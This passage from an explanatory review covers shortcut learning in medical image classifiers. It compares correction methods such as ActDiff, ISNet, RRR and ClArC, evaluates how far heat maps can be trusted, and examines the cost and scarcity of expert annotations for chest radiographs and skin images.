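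Training on masked images lowered performance by only 0.03 when the mask was a large circle, but with the pneumonia boxes the network did no better than guessing. A box around pneumonia leaves out most of the chest, including healthy lung that a network could use for comparison. The network also had to classify whole radiographs after training, and it had seen none like them.

Viviano and colleagues suspected that their search had not allowed a small enough λ for ActDiff, so they lowered the minimum from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹⁶. For an enlarged heart, the selected λ was the new minimum, which effectively switched off the penalty, so the AUC returned to 0.93. For pneumonia, the selected λ was about 10⁻¹⁵, but the AUC was still only 0.61.

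The same search produced a more puzzling result for pneumonia with the reversed link. With a λ of about one trillionth, ActDiff had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.20 for ordinary training. Viviano and colleagues suggest that small boxes make the penalty strong even when λ is tiny. This explanation is hard to accept because the two representations would have to differ enormously for such a small λ to matter.

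Another part of the ActDiff setup may explain these results. For example, the network processes the scrambled images during training, which can change the running averages that its normalization layers use at test time. This could happen even if the penalty's weight were zero, and the effect would be larger when small boxes leave most of the image scrambled. If so, the penalty itself may have contributed little to either the gain in the second task or the drop in performance.

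Choosing λ is another difficulty. In the main experiments, the validation images had the same reversed link as the test images, so the search could favor settings that suited the test. Viviano and colleagues repeated the experiments with validation images that had the same link as the training data. They fixed λ at 1 and trained each network five times.

For an enlarged heart, GradMask and training on masked images still did better than ordinary training, with test AUCs of 0.74 and 0.78 compared with 0.64. For pneumonia, ActDiff no longer did better than ordinary training, with an AUC of 0.33 compared with 0.37. Its λ had changed only from 1.6 to 1 and its other settings were the same, so the main difference was probably that the validation images no longer helped the team choose when to stop training.

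This failure did not show up in validation, where ActDiff's AUC for pneumonia was 0.83. Viviano and colleagues recommend choosing λ on images from a different environment than the training data, which a developer can do without knowing exactly what the shortcut is. This requires a second source of labeled images, and a hospital that supplies them can no longer serve as the held-out site.

Corrections that use no masks have similar problems. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes such methods as highly sensitive to the strength of the correction and proposes a procedure for choosing it. Müller and Berens varied the strength of the link between cue and label and found that it affected how much a network relied on the cue. The methods they tested improved classification when the link in the training data was strong, and most of the gains in the radiograph experiments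 also occurred under that condition.

### A penalty that improved both

In at least one study, heat maps and accuracy at outside hospitals improved together. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, trained a classifier called ISNet to ignore everything outside the lungs. For the COVID-19 task, another neural network, not a radiologist, drew the lung masks.

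ISNet penalizes heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's score for a label back through the layers and gives each input a share in proportion to its contribution. If one input contributes 4 to a unit's output of 6 and another contributes 2, the first receives two-thirds of the unit's share and the second one-third.

Two details of the penalty address weaknesses of simpler versions:

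- It compares attribution outside the lungs with the average attribution inside them. A network cannot satisfy it by becoming less sensitive to the whole image, which is what Ghitu and colleagues found RRR had done on skin images.
- It covers the heat map for every label. If it covered only the predicted label, a network could still use a hospital token to lower the scores of the other labels.

The team trained on images whose classes came from different sources and tested on images from other hospitals. The table gives the AUCs from these tests. GAIN is a method that penalizes GradCAM heat maps.

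| Training method | COVID-19 | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.808 | 0.576 |
| RRR | 0.775 | 0.728 |
| GAIN | 0.724 | 0.676 |
| ISNet | 0.952 | 0.809 |

A developer relying on internal tests would have chosen the tuberculosis classifier that performed worse on outside images. On images from the training sources, the ordinary network had an average F1 above 0.985 and ISNet had 0.974. On the outside images, the ordinary network's F1 fell to 0.566 and ISNet's to 0.738.

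Bassi and colleagues also tested directly whether the networks used the background. They added a triangle, circle or square to each training image, depending on the diagnosis. When they tested the COVID-19 networks, the ordinary network's F1 was 0.775 with the same shapes, 0.434 with no shapes and 0.195 with shapes that pointed to the wrong diagnosis. ISNet's F1 was 0.775 in all three tests.

This test doesn't depend on a heat map, so it is much stronger evidence that the network ignored the shapes than a dark background in the map would be. GAIN's F1 fell from 0.41 with matching shapes to 0.22 with misleading ones. Bassi and colleagues warn that a network trained with a GradCAM penalty can produce maps with a dark background while still using it.

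The results do not contradict those of Viviano and colleagues. The two teams used different penalties, and in the COVID-19 and tuberculosis data, images from different sources differed strongly outside the lungs, where a lung mask helps most. ISNet could still use a cue inside the lungs, such as a chest drain.

In *Learning To Focus*, Hossain and colleagues (2026) also report better classification and better-placed attention on eight datasets that include skin images and radiographs. The better-placed attention may not have caused the better classification, since an extra training term can also help by preventing a network from memorizing its training images.

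### Judging individual diagnoses by their heat maps

Developers and doctors also use heat maps to decide whether to trust a particular diagnosis. Chapagai and colleagues tested this with two networks, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, both trained on NIH images. They evaluated each network on 303,768 decisions, where a decision was the network's answer about one finding in one radiograph. The radiographs came from three sites: the NIH, Stanford, and a pair of hospitals in Hanoi counted as one.

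The team measured how plausible a heat map was by how strongly it concentrated on the chest. Software outlined the chest in each image. They then divided the share of attribution inside the outline by the share of the image that the outline covered. If the chest filled 60% of an image and contained 90% of the attribution, the score would be 1.5. Evenly spread attribution would score 1.

The main question was whether this score could separate correct positive findings from false alarms, which made up between 47% and 66% of all positive findings. The table gives the AUC for this task. Confidence here means how far the network's output was from its decision threshold.

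| Network and site | Heat map on the chest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.524 | 0.660 |

Confidence was only a modest guide to the networks' errors, but the heat maps were worse. The team then built an error detector from two measures of confidence, calibrated it at the NIH, and tested whether adding the heat-map score improved it. The confidence intervals ruled out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any of the three sites.

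Among the DenseNet-121's NIH findings with similar confidence, those with heat maps more concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong, but in Hanoi such findings were more likely to be right. A detector calibrated at the NIH therefore adjusted its estimates in the wrong direction in Hanoi, and adding the heat-map score lowered its AUC by 0.023.

Chapagai and colleagues think that much of the reversal came from differences between hospitals in which findings the network reported and how often each was wrong. The NIH labels were also less reliable, and the Hanoi images were all taken from the same view. Recalibrating the detector with labels from Hanoi gave the heat-map score a positive weight but did not clearly improve the detection of false alarms. Local recalibration helped somewhat with missed findings, by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four comparisons at outside sites.

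A plausible heat map gives little information because a confident false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease. The map for a false alarm therefore falls on the chest, as it would for a correct finding.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the related practice of inspecting heat maps to find out whether a network has learned a shortcut. They pasted a hospital tag onto hand radiographs of children who had not reached puberty and trained networks to estimate bone age. They also used knee radiographs and pictures of dogs, with other cues such as stripes or a blurred background.

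The maps could reveal a visible tag if the developer already suspected it and examined images that contained it. They were much less useful for blur or a cue the developer did not know about. They could also wrongly suggest a shortcut by highlighting a cue the network did not use.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge whether dog classifiers were ready for use. Heat maps did not help them detect the faulty classifiers, even when the researchers had told them which cues to look for.

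Neither study trained a network on expert marks. Chapagai and colleagues compared different diagnoses by the same network, whereas a correction study compares two networks on the same images. Training on radiologists' boxes could make a network more accurate overall even if its heat maps couldn't be used to tell which of its remaining diagnoses were wrong. The findings are a reason not to use heat maps as a safety check at a new hospital or as the main evidence that a correction worked, but they are not evidence that training on expert marks fails.

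### What a correction study should measure

To find out whether marks corrected a classifier, a study needs three measurements of accuracy, each for both the corrected network and an ordinary one trained with equal care:

1. **Accuracy at a held-out site.** This is closest to what a clinic needs to know. It should include sensitivity and specificity at a threshold chosen beforehand, as well as AUC, because the ranking of patients can transfer to a new hospital when the threshold does not.
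2. **Accuracy with the cue added or removed.** The edit should leave the lesion or lung unchanged. Adding the cue to images with the opposite label is the most demanding version, since it pushes the network toward the wrong answer.
3. **Accuracy where no shortcut is present.** Here, the study trains and tests both networks on data in which the cue does not predict the label. Any loss in the corrected network is a cost of the correction.

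No single measurement is enough to show that a network improved because it stopped using the cue. A corrected network could do better at a new hospital because of a different learning rate or image size, while still using the cue. It could also pass the image-editing test by ignoring the disease along with the cue, since a network that gives every image the same score is unaffected by any edit.

A network trained on data without the shortcut is also a useful reference for the first two measurements, because it indicates roughly how much a correction could recover. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) makes this comparison for a method in which a network trained on a small, balanced set guides another trained on a larger, biased one. In many of the tests on chest, skin and brain images,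 the guided network performed about as well as one trained on unbiased data. In the enlarged-heart experiment, by contrast, the same kind of reference had an AUC of 0.93, while the best correction reached 0.77.

Heat maps can still help researchers choose which cue to edit, as they did when DeGrave and colleagues decided to swap the markers in COVID-19 radiographs.

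## Why are expert marks scarce?

Correcting a classifier with expert marks requires marked training images, and the large public collections contain very few. Chapagai and colleagues tested their networks on 21,834 NIH radiographs, only 171 of which (0.8%) had a radiologist's box. The proportion is the same in the full NIH collection, where 880 of 112,120 images have boxes. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) reports that all 880 are in the official test set, so a developer who follows the official split has no boxes to train on.

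### Counting the marked images

Expert marks are also scarce in CheXpert. Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience outlined findings in its validation and test sets, which contain 234 and 668 radiographs respectively, according to *SHAMSUL* (2023). The 223,414 training images have no outlines.

VinDr-CXR, the Vietnamese collection, is much larger. *VinDr-CXR* (2020), the paper that introduced it, describes 18,000 radiographs that radiologists checked for abnormalities and marked with boxes, out of more than 100,000 images supplied by hospitals. Of the 18,000, 15,000 are for training. Some private collections are larger still. Luo and colleagues had 34,501 radiographs, and Kim, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Did You Get What You Paid For?*, used 121,356 that radiologists had annotated for Lunit, a medical imaging company.

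In dermatology, outlines of whole lesions are fairly common, but marks that explain a diagnosis are rare. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked 14 dermatologists to mark the features that supported the diagnosis in 3,611 dermoscopic images. Of two earlier studies of this kind, one used 1,023 lesions and the other used 554 images.

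| Collection | Images | Images with location marks |
|---|---|---|
| NIH-CXR14 | 112,120 | 880 (boxes) |
| CheXpert, training set | 223,414 | 0 |
| CheXpert, images tested by Chapagai and colleagues | 720 | 426 (outlines) |
| VinDr-CXR, test set | 3,000 | 774 (boxes) |
| ISIC, public dermoscopic images | over 120,000 | 14,967 (lesion outlines) |
| Chanda and colleagues | 3,611 | 3,611 (diagnostic features) |

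A missing box means different things in different datasets. Radiologists examined every VinDr-CXR image, so a missing box there means they found nothing to mark. In the NIH collection, it nearly always means that nobody was asked to draw one.

The ISIC Archive has grown much faster than its supply of lesion outlines. *Handling Inter-Annotator Agreement for Automated Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2019) reports outlines for 13,779 of the 23,907 images then available, or 58%. Since then, the number of images has grown roughly fivefold, while the number with outlines has risen by about 9%. The outlines have also become harder to get because the archive's current download tools don't provide them. Abhishek and colleagues had to assemble their collection from earlier downloads and contact other people for the accompanying information.

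### Minutes per image

Rueckel and colleagues estimate that an experienced radiologist needs one to two minutes just to read a chest radiograph. Drawing adds time that varies with the kind of mark. In *Innovative Quantitative Analysis for Disease Progression Assessment in Familial Cerebral Cavernous Malformations* (2024), clinicians took about 96 minutes to trace lesions in 50 brain images but only 25 minutes to draw boxes around them. Recording an expert's gaze is also quick, but *On Smart Gaze based Annotation of Histopathology Images* (2022) notes that it captures only a region's approximate shape and size.

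At those rates, tracing findings in all 112,120 NIH radiographs would take one specialist about 3,600 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Drawing boxes instead would take about 930 hours. These estimates are rough, because brain lesions differ from chest findings and many of the radiographs would need no marks.

A few cases can take much longer to annotate than the average. *On the construction of a large-scale database* reports times for outlining defects in 1,500 lung scans made with a radioactive tracer. The median was 1.7 minutes, but the mean was 3.5 and the slowest took almost 25. Annotators were also hard to find. The team recruited eight nuclear medicine fellows but lost five because their annotations were unsatisfactory or their schedules kept them from continuing.

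Richer annotations take even longer. For *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), radiologists explained their reasoning aloud for each image and could draw boxes while they spoke. The recordings lasted 7 to 12 minutes per image, and the radiologists then had to correct the transcripts.

These figures measure time, not money. Kim and colleagues, who studied annotation cost directly, also used effort as a stand-in for cost and left actual payments for future work.

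### Second readers and disputed borders

Careful projects have several experts read each image, which multiplies the work. Luo and colleagues used two radiologists per image, which required about 69,000 readings, plus a senior colleague's time to settle disagreements. *An Accurate and Explainable Deep Learning System Improves Interobserver Agreement* (2022) describes how a group of 17 radiologists labeled VinDr-CXR, with three reading each training image and five reading each test image. The 18,000 public images therefore needed 60,000 readings, which would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours at one to two minutes each, not counting the time to draw boxes.

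Some datasets have only one expert mark each image. Six radiologists drew boxes on 1,749 radiographs for *A novel abnormality annotation database for COVID-19 affected frontal lung X-rays*, but only one read each image because the team wanted to release the data during the pandemic. Each NIH box also came from one radiologist. According to Qiu, the radiologist first saw the disease label that software had extracted from the report, so the box is not an independent check on that label.

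Second readers matter because experts often disagree. The usual measure of agreement between two outlines is the Dice score, which is twice the area they share divided by the sum of their areas. It is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't overlap. If two outlines each cover 100 pixels and share 78 of them, the score is 0.78.

That is also the average for pairs of outlines in the collection that Abhishek and colleagues assembled, in which 2,394 images have more than one outline. The median is higher, at 0.86, so most pairs agree fairly well. But 236 images have an average score below 0.5, and 23 have outlines that don't overlap at all. Some of the disagreement comes from the drawing tools. Outlines made with the fill tool agreed well with each other but less well with those made by other methods.

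Annotators agree slightly less on how to outline malignant lesions than benign ones. *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2025), a companion study of the same images, reports a mean Dice score of 0.753 for malignant lesions and 0.791 for benign ones. The difference is small, but it is a problem for GradMask and ActDiff, because an outline that cuts off an irregular border trains the network to ignore a sign of melanoma.

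Chest findings can have even vaguer borders. *CheXseg* (2021) compares outlines from a model and from radiologists with reference outlines drawn by other radiologists. The model's overlap with the reference was 30% higher than the radiologists' for pleural effusion and 156% higher for atelectasis. The model may simply have learned the habits of the people who drew the reference.

Radiologists agree much more about roughly where a finding is than about its exact outline. Chapagai and colleagues report that when radiologists marked the single most representative point of each of 520 CheXpert findings, 88.8% of the points fell inside the reference outline. A correction that needs only a rough location could therefore use marks that are quicker to make and more consistent than full outlines.

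Clinicians agree less on the reasons for a diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues asked clinicians to justify their diagnosis by choosing features from a fixed list. The Dice score here compares lists of features instead of areas, and it averaged only 0.28 between two clinicians' choices for the same image.

One annotator's preferences can therefore strongly affect a model. One dermatologist in that study annotated all 3,611 images, while the other 13 each annotated 200 to 300 lesions. One of the annotators had labeled most of the benign moles "melanoma simulator", a harmless mole that resembles melanoma. This label became the most common explanation for the trained model's benign predictions, and many of the clinicians who tested the model disagreed with it.

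### Privacy and free labels

Privacy rules add work before annotation starts. For *Pneumothorax detection and segmentation from chest X-ray radiographs*, three radiologists at a hospital in the Philippines spent time on the clerical job of collecting the images and removing personal information from the files. Annotators' privacy also limits how developers can use their marks. Abhishek and colleagues say that nine of their 16 annotators were board-certified dermatologists but do not identify which nine, because the details could reveal who they are, so a developer can't select only the dermatologists' outlines. It is hard to know how many marked images never leave the hospitals that hold them, because unpublished collections are seldom counted.

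Hospitals already have a written report for nearly every radiograph, and software can turn millions of these reports into labels at almost no cost per image, so developers have a strong reason not to pay for expert marks. Kim and colleagues estimated how much performance developers would lose by using such labels. They imitated the software by adding random errors to radiologists' labels until the F1 score was 0.80. When trained on all 121,356 images, a classifier had an AUC of 0.929 with the faulty labels and 0.937 with the radiologists' own yes-or-no labels.

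Real report labels are probably worse than this simulation suggests, because their errors are not random. Software that misreads a phrase will misread it every time. Qiu cites a radiologist who reviewed about 700 images from the NIH collection and one other, and found that the share of positive labels that were correct was mostly 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the collections' documentation claimed.

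The comparison also leaves out better performance outside the training hospital, the benefit that matters most for shortcut cues. Luo and colleagues' boxes made little difference at the training hospital but a large difference for fractures elsewhere, so a developer who judges marks by internal AUC will tend to undervalue them.

### Why marks on artifacts are rarer still

Clinicians normally outline what they would mention in a report. This includes some medical devices, which a few collections mark. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) lists "support devices" among the ten classes that radiologists outlined in CheXpert, and the six radiologists in the COVID-19 project drew boxes around pacemakers, valves and tubes as well as disease. But a hospital's lettering on an image or a ruler beside a mole has no diagnostic meaning, so a clinician has no reason to outline it unless a researcher asks.

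Researchers will ask experts to mark a cue only after suspecting it. Zech and colleagues noticed one department's reversed images only after their experiment, and Friedrich and colleagues noticed the dark corners only after correcting a network for patches. In both cases, the researchers would have spent the annotation budget before knowing what to mark.

Experts may also have to mark images again at each new hospital, because a mask over one hospital's lead marker doesn't help with another's. For skin images, ordinary lesion outlines could replace many of the missing artifact marks, since Chanda and colleagues point out that the common artifacts are almost always beside the lesion. Lung outlines are less useful for chest drains, which can appear inside the outline.

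Even simple tags for a well-known cue are scarce. Neither CheXpert nor the NIH collection came with labels for chest drains, and producing them has taken researchers some effort. For *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023), radiologists listed the terms for drains that appear in reports, and software searched for them in reports from a different collection, MIMIC-CXR. The researchers then trained a network on the resulting labels and used it to tag the NIH images.

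*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* trained a drain detector on the tags that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues released for CheXpert. The detector had an AUC of 0.84 on just 60 test images, so the paper kept only radiographs with very high or very low scores. This reduces errors but probably also removes the drains that are hardest to see.

### Which marks need a specialist?

Non-experts can recognize many artifacts. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tagged rulers and ink themselves. They did not compare their tags with a dermatologist's, but recognizing a ruler takes little medical judgment.

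Chest drains are harder for non-experts to label because they can look like other tubes and wires. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023), two team members without medical training studied annotation guides and then labeled 3,709 NIH radiographs. The team kept the 3,543 images on which both said they were certain. A detector trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.921 on the non-experts' test labels and 0.896 on a board-certified radiologist's labels, which the team had held back until near the end of the study.

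The same two non-experts labeled four kinds of tube in 1,011 images from PadChest. The team compared their labels with PadChest's existing ones using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.91 for tracheostomy tubes, which enter through the neck, and 0.72 for chest drains, but agreement was only moderate for feeding and breathing tubes. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in PadChest's labels, since software had extracted about 90% of them from reports.

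By comparison, specialists often disagree about disease. Three radiologists who classified 1,000 chest radiographs for *MarkIt* reached a kappa of 0.63 across seven findings. The two studies used different images and slightly different versions of kappa, so the numbers are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that finding a drain is easier than diagnosing pneumonia.

Cheplygina and colleagues caution that paid crowd workers might do worse than their annotators, who put a lot of effort into learning the task. They also say that non-expert labels may help with training but should never support a claim that one algorithm is better than another. This limit matters in shortcut research because the labels used for training often also define the test groups.

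Non-specialists can sometimes outline disease too, if they have help. In *Development and evaluation of a 3D annotation software* (2020), three people with technical backgrounds and three with medical backgrounds used partly automatic tools to outline COVID-19 damage in ten CT scans. Measured against the reference, the technical group had an average Dice score of 0.719 and the medical group 0.689. The technical group was no faster, and both groups took over 20 minutes per scan. Ten scans are too few to show that medical training makes no difference, but the result suggests that good tools can reduce the need for it.

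Rueckel and colleagues divided the work by skill. Two fourth-year medical students outlined many of the collapsed lungs, a radiology resident reviewed questionable cases, and expert radiologists verified every outline used in training. Checking an outline should take less time than drawing one, so this is a sensible way to use specialists when the outlines mark disease. For rulers, stickers and lettering, a specialist's time is probably better spent deciding which objects are irrelevant than outlining them.

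### How few marks are enough?

Kim and colleagues provide the clearest data on quantity. They trained classifiers for ten chest findings on samples of different sizes, with and without location marks. They used the marks for a second training task, predicting where each finding was. They simulated the boxes from the radiologists' outlines. The table gives average AUCs.

| Training images | Yes-or-no labels | With boxes | With outlines |
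|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0.653 | 0.675 | 0.689 |
| 6,000 | 0.840 | 0.812 | 0.821 |
| 12,000 | 0.904 | 0.885 | 0.898 |
| 30,000 | 0.924 | 0.943 | 0.946 |
| 60,000 | 0.929 | 0.949 | 0.953 |
| 121,356 | 0.937 | 0.958 | 0.959 |

The marks gave no consistent benefit with 12,000 images or fewer, but improved performance by about 0.02 with 30,000 or more. Training on 30,000 images with boxes worked slightly better than training on all 121,356 without them. Boxes worked almost as well as outlines throughout, so the extra time spent tracing outlines did little to improve classification.

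The results of Chanda and colleagues fit this pattern. They trained a skin classifier on 2,646 of their marked images, with a penalty that pulled its GradCAM heat maps toward the regions dermatologists had marked. The maps became far more concentrated on the lesion, but balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 81%, against 80% for an ordinary classifier. Both tests used images from the same sources as the training data. Fewer marks could still help at new hospitals, as they did for Luo and colleagues, whose smaller box model trained on only 5,763 images.

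Rueckel and colleagues also obtained encouraging results with a few thousand marks. They trained one algorithm on 4,992 images of collapsed lungs, 47% of them with outlines, and a second on 3,993, all with outlines. They tested both on radiographs from a Munich hospital that supplied none of the first algorithm's training images and about 3% of the second's. The AUC for detecting a collapsed lung on one side was 0.726 for the first algorithm and 0.877 for the second. The second algorithm's performance also depended less on whether the image showed a drain. Its AUC was 0.892 for cases with drains and 0.831 for those without, compared with 0.767 and 0.601 for the first.

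The narrower gap can't be attributed to the outlines alone, because the second algorithm also learned from images from several additional clinics. Still, it is what one would expect if outlining the disease made the drain less useful as a cue, and this did not require anyone to outline the drains.

The smallest experiment is in *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning for Medical Image Diagnosis* (Uddin, Wang and Santosh, 2025). Few-shot learning aims to classify images from only a few examples per class. The network received three examples of each of three classes, averaged its internal representations of the examples in each class, and assigned a new image to the class with the nearest average. An extra loss term, with a weight of 0.10, increased when the GradCAM map for the new image did not match an expert's mask.

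The team tested this on VinDr-CXR boxes and on expert outlines of brain tumors from the BraTS collection. Training consisted of many short rounds, and the table gives accuracy for three training schedules. Random guessing would give about 33% if the classes were equally common.

| Images | Schedule | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 7 × 60 rounds | 50.7% | 73.3% |
| Chest | 10 × 30 rounds | 54.3% | 67.3% |
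| Chest | 15 × 20 rounds | 51.2% | 54.5% |
| Brain | 7 × 60 rounds | 77.1% | 83.6% |
| Brain | 10 × 30 rounds | 68.1% | 69.4% |
| Brain | 15 × 20 rounds | 68.5% | 72.1% |

The marks helped every time, by about 1 to 23 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives the chest improvement as 54.3% to 73.3%, comparing each method's best schedule. The result also depended heavily on the weight of the extra term. Halving that weight to 0.05 cut the guided chest accuracy from 73.3% to 55.4%. The paper reports no repeated runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

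The "few-shot" method used more than nine marked images. Each training round drew a new set of nine images, each of which needed a mask. The best schedule had 420 rounds, or 3,780 uses of a marked image, though the same image could appear more than once. The paper does not say how many different marked images the network saw, and it did not test the network at another hospital.

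## Can software draw the marks instead of clinicians?

Software can draw masks around many visible artifacts well enough for an explanation penalty to work, although the best evidence comes from artifacts that researchers added to the images. It can also find possible artifacts that nobody had thought to mark, but a person still has to judge whether each one is an artifact or a sign of disease. The main studies did not test their corrected networks on data from a held-out site.

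### From odd explanations to a mask

The color rules behind the first patch masks worked for only one cue, because a programmer had to know in advance what a patch looks like. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, start from a trained network and look for anything unusual in how it reaches its answers. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Software computes an attribution map for each image and groups images with similar maps. A group that sits apart from the rest may share an artifact. A second tool takes one internal feature of the network at a time and shows the image regions where that feature contributed most to the output.
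2. A person looks at the odd groups and features and decides which ones reflect an artifact. The images that show it receive a tag.
3. Software fits a linear classifier that separates tagged from untagged images using their activations, the numbers that one internal layer produces. The classifier's weights form a concept direction, which represents the artifact inside the network.
4. Software traces the direction back to the pixels, and a threshold turns the resulting heat map into a mask.
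5. The developer corrects the network with RRR or CDEP, which need the mask, or with ClArC, which needs only the direction.
6. The developer pastes the artifact into test images, measures how much the network still responds to it, and starts again if other artifacts remain.

In the fourth step, the software multiplies each activation by the matching entry of the direction. If three activations are 2, 0 and 1 and the direction is (0.5, 0.8, −0.2), the products are 1.0, 0 and −0.2, which add up to an artifact score of 0.8. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method ISNet uses for its heat maps, then passes these products back through the earlier layers. The mask therefore covers the pixels the network uses to recognize the artifact, which may be only part of the object.

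### Correcting a network along a direction

ClArC, short for class artifact compensation, comes from Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. It changes the activations directly:

new activations = activations + γ × direction

The number γ (gamma) sets how far to move, and the two versions of the method choose it differently. Augmentative ClArC (a-ClArC) adds the artifact's direction to images of every class while the network trains further, so the artifact no longer predicts the label. On the ISIC images, this imitates the missing examples of malignant lesions with colored patches. Projective ClArC (p-ClArC) needs no further training. Whenever the network processes an image, p-ClArC sets the activation along the artifact's direction to the average for images without the artifact.

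Both versions can represent a cue that has no location, such as brightness, but the direction captures whatever distinguishes the tagged images from the others. Anders and colleagues encountered this problem in a collection of everyday photographs, where some pictures of stoles had rounded corners. All of those pictures also showed the same person in the same blue stole, so the direction represented both, and at one layer the correction mainly reduced the network's use of the stole. A "patch direction" could similarly capture the difference in scale between patched and other ISIC images.

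### Results on patches, ink and rulers

Pahde and colleagues tested the procedure on 25,331 ISIC images with eight diagnoses. They retrained only the last fully connected layers for ten passes through the data. Software drew all the masks. To test the networks, they used the same masks to cut patches out of some images and paste them into others. The table gives percentages for VGG-16.

| Correction for patches | Relevance on patches | F1, patches pasted in | F1, original images |
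|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 59.7 | 73.9 |
| RRR | 14.3 | 64.2 | 71.8 |
| CDEP | 23.7 | 62.8 | 73.9 |
| p-ClArC | 41.9 | 61.8 | 74.0 |
| a-ClArC | 42.8 | 62.4 | 70.3 |

Pasting in patches lowered the ordinary network's F1 by 14.2 points. RRR recovered 4.5 of those points but lowered F1 on the original images by 2.1, while CDEP recovered 3.1 without lowering F1 on the original images. Some of the 14.2-point drop may be impossible to recover, because a pasted patch can cover part of the lesion. RRR also raised F1 on pasted images with the two other networks, by 2.2 points for ResNet-18 and 1.8 for EfficientNet-B0. The paper gives no measure of variation between training runs, so gains of this size are only suggestive.

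The relevance figures are a poor guide to how much each method helps. RRR cut the share of attribution on patches by more than two-thirds and p-ClArC cut it by less than a tenth, but their F1 scores on pasted images differed by only 2.4 points. The same automatic masks were also used for both training and scoring, so if a mask missed part of a patch, neither the penalty nor the relevance score would include that part.

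*S²COPE* (2026) measures how often a patch makes a different classifier classify a cancer as benign, which an F1 score across eight diagnoses doesn't measure. After researchers pasted patches into malignant images that the classifier had diagnosed correctly, it misclassified 74.9% of them. The paper's software had generated descriptions such as "green circular patch" without anyone naming the artifact, and a filter based on these descriptions found images containing artifacts with 95.5% precision and 83.4% recall. Retraining on the filtered data cut the error rate to 59.9%, which is still very high. The method did need existing patch labels to determine which descriptions to filter on.

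### Correcting one artifact after another

Pahde and colleagues also corrected VGG-16 for ink, then patches, then rulers, keeping each earlier RRR penalty in place. Each cell in the middle two columns gives the percentages for ink, patches and rulers, in that order.

| Corrected so far | Relevance on each artifact | F1 with each artifact pasted in | F1, original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.4 / 45.5 / 24.2 | 61.3 / 59.7 / 60.5 | 73.9 |
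| Ink | 13.1 / 35.0 / 21.3 | 61.6 / 61.0 / 60.7 | 73.8 |
| Ink, patches | 12.8 / 16.8 / 16.8 | 61.5 / 63.6 / 61.1 | 73.9 |
| Ink, patches, rulers | 14.6 / 15.7 / 8.5 | 62.0 / 63.4 / 64.0 | 74.0 |

As the team corrected the network for ink and patches, relevance on rulers fell even before the team penalized it. Some internal features may respond to more than one artifact. By the end, F1 had risen by 3.7 points on images with pasted patches and 3.5 on images with rulers, but by only 0.7 on images with ink. Performance on the original images was unchanged.

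Retraining only the last layers may explain why no new shortcut appeared, since the network could only reweight features it already had. Pahde and colleagues warn that new shortcuts might emerge if developers retrain more of the network to remove a stronger bias.

Pahde and colleagues tested a strong bias by writing the words "Clever Hans" on 10% of the melanoma images used for training, at random sizes and positions. When every test image carried the text, VGG-16's accuracy dropped from 86.9% to 19.1%, presumably because it classified almost every image as melanoma. RRR raised accuracy to only 32.4%, and the other corrections hardly helped. The researchers conclude that the signal was too strong for VGG-16 to learn another strategy in its last layers.

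The other networks' reliance on the same text was easier to correct. F1 on images with the text rose from 39.0% to 70.4% for ResNet-18 with RRR, and from 38.8% to 72.4% for EfficientNet-B0 with a-ClArC. The best correction for one network may not suit another.

### A lead marker that reveals the size of a hand

Pahde and colleagues also trained networks to estimate bone age from 12,611 radiographs of children's hands. Radiographers mark the left hand with a lead letter "L". The dataset scales all hands to a similar size, so the letter looks larger beside a young child's hand, and the networks had learned to use its size as a cue. The researchers found this shortcut only with the tool that examines internal features, not by grouping the attribution maps.

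With RRR and automatic masks, the share of VGG-16's relevance on the pasted letter fell from 29.6% to 9.6%. F1 rose from 61.4% to 66.1% on images with pasted letters and from 76.6% to 77.4% on the original images.

Recognizing this as a shortcut takes some medical knowledge. Hands grow with age, so the relative size of the letter does carry information about the child. But doctors often order a bone-age test because a child is unusually short or tall, and they want to know how mature the bones are. For such a child, an estimate based on hand size could miss the mismatch between size and bone maturity that the test is meant to detect.

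### Finding pacemakers and correcting brightness

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, extended the procedure to four medical datasets: the ISIC images, 10,662 images from endoscopies of the digestive tract, 28,878 CheXpert radiographs and 21,837 electrocardiograms. They also added a tagging loop in which software scores every image by its activation along the concept direction, a person checks the highest-scoring untagged images, and the software refits the direction with the corrected tags.

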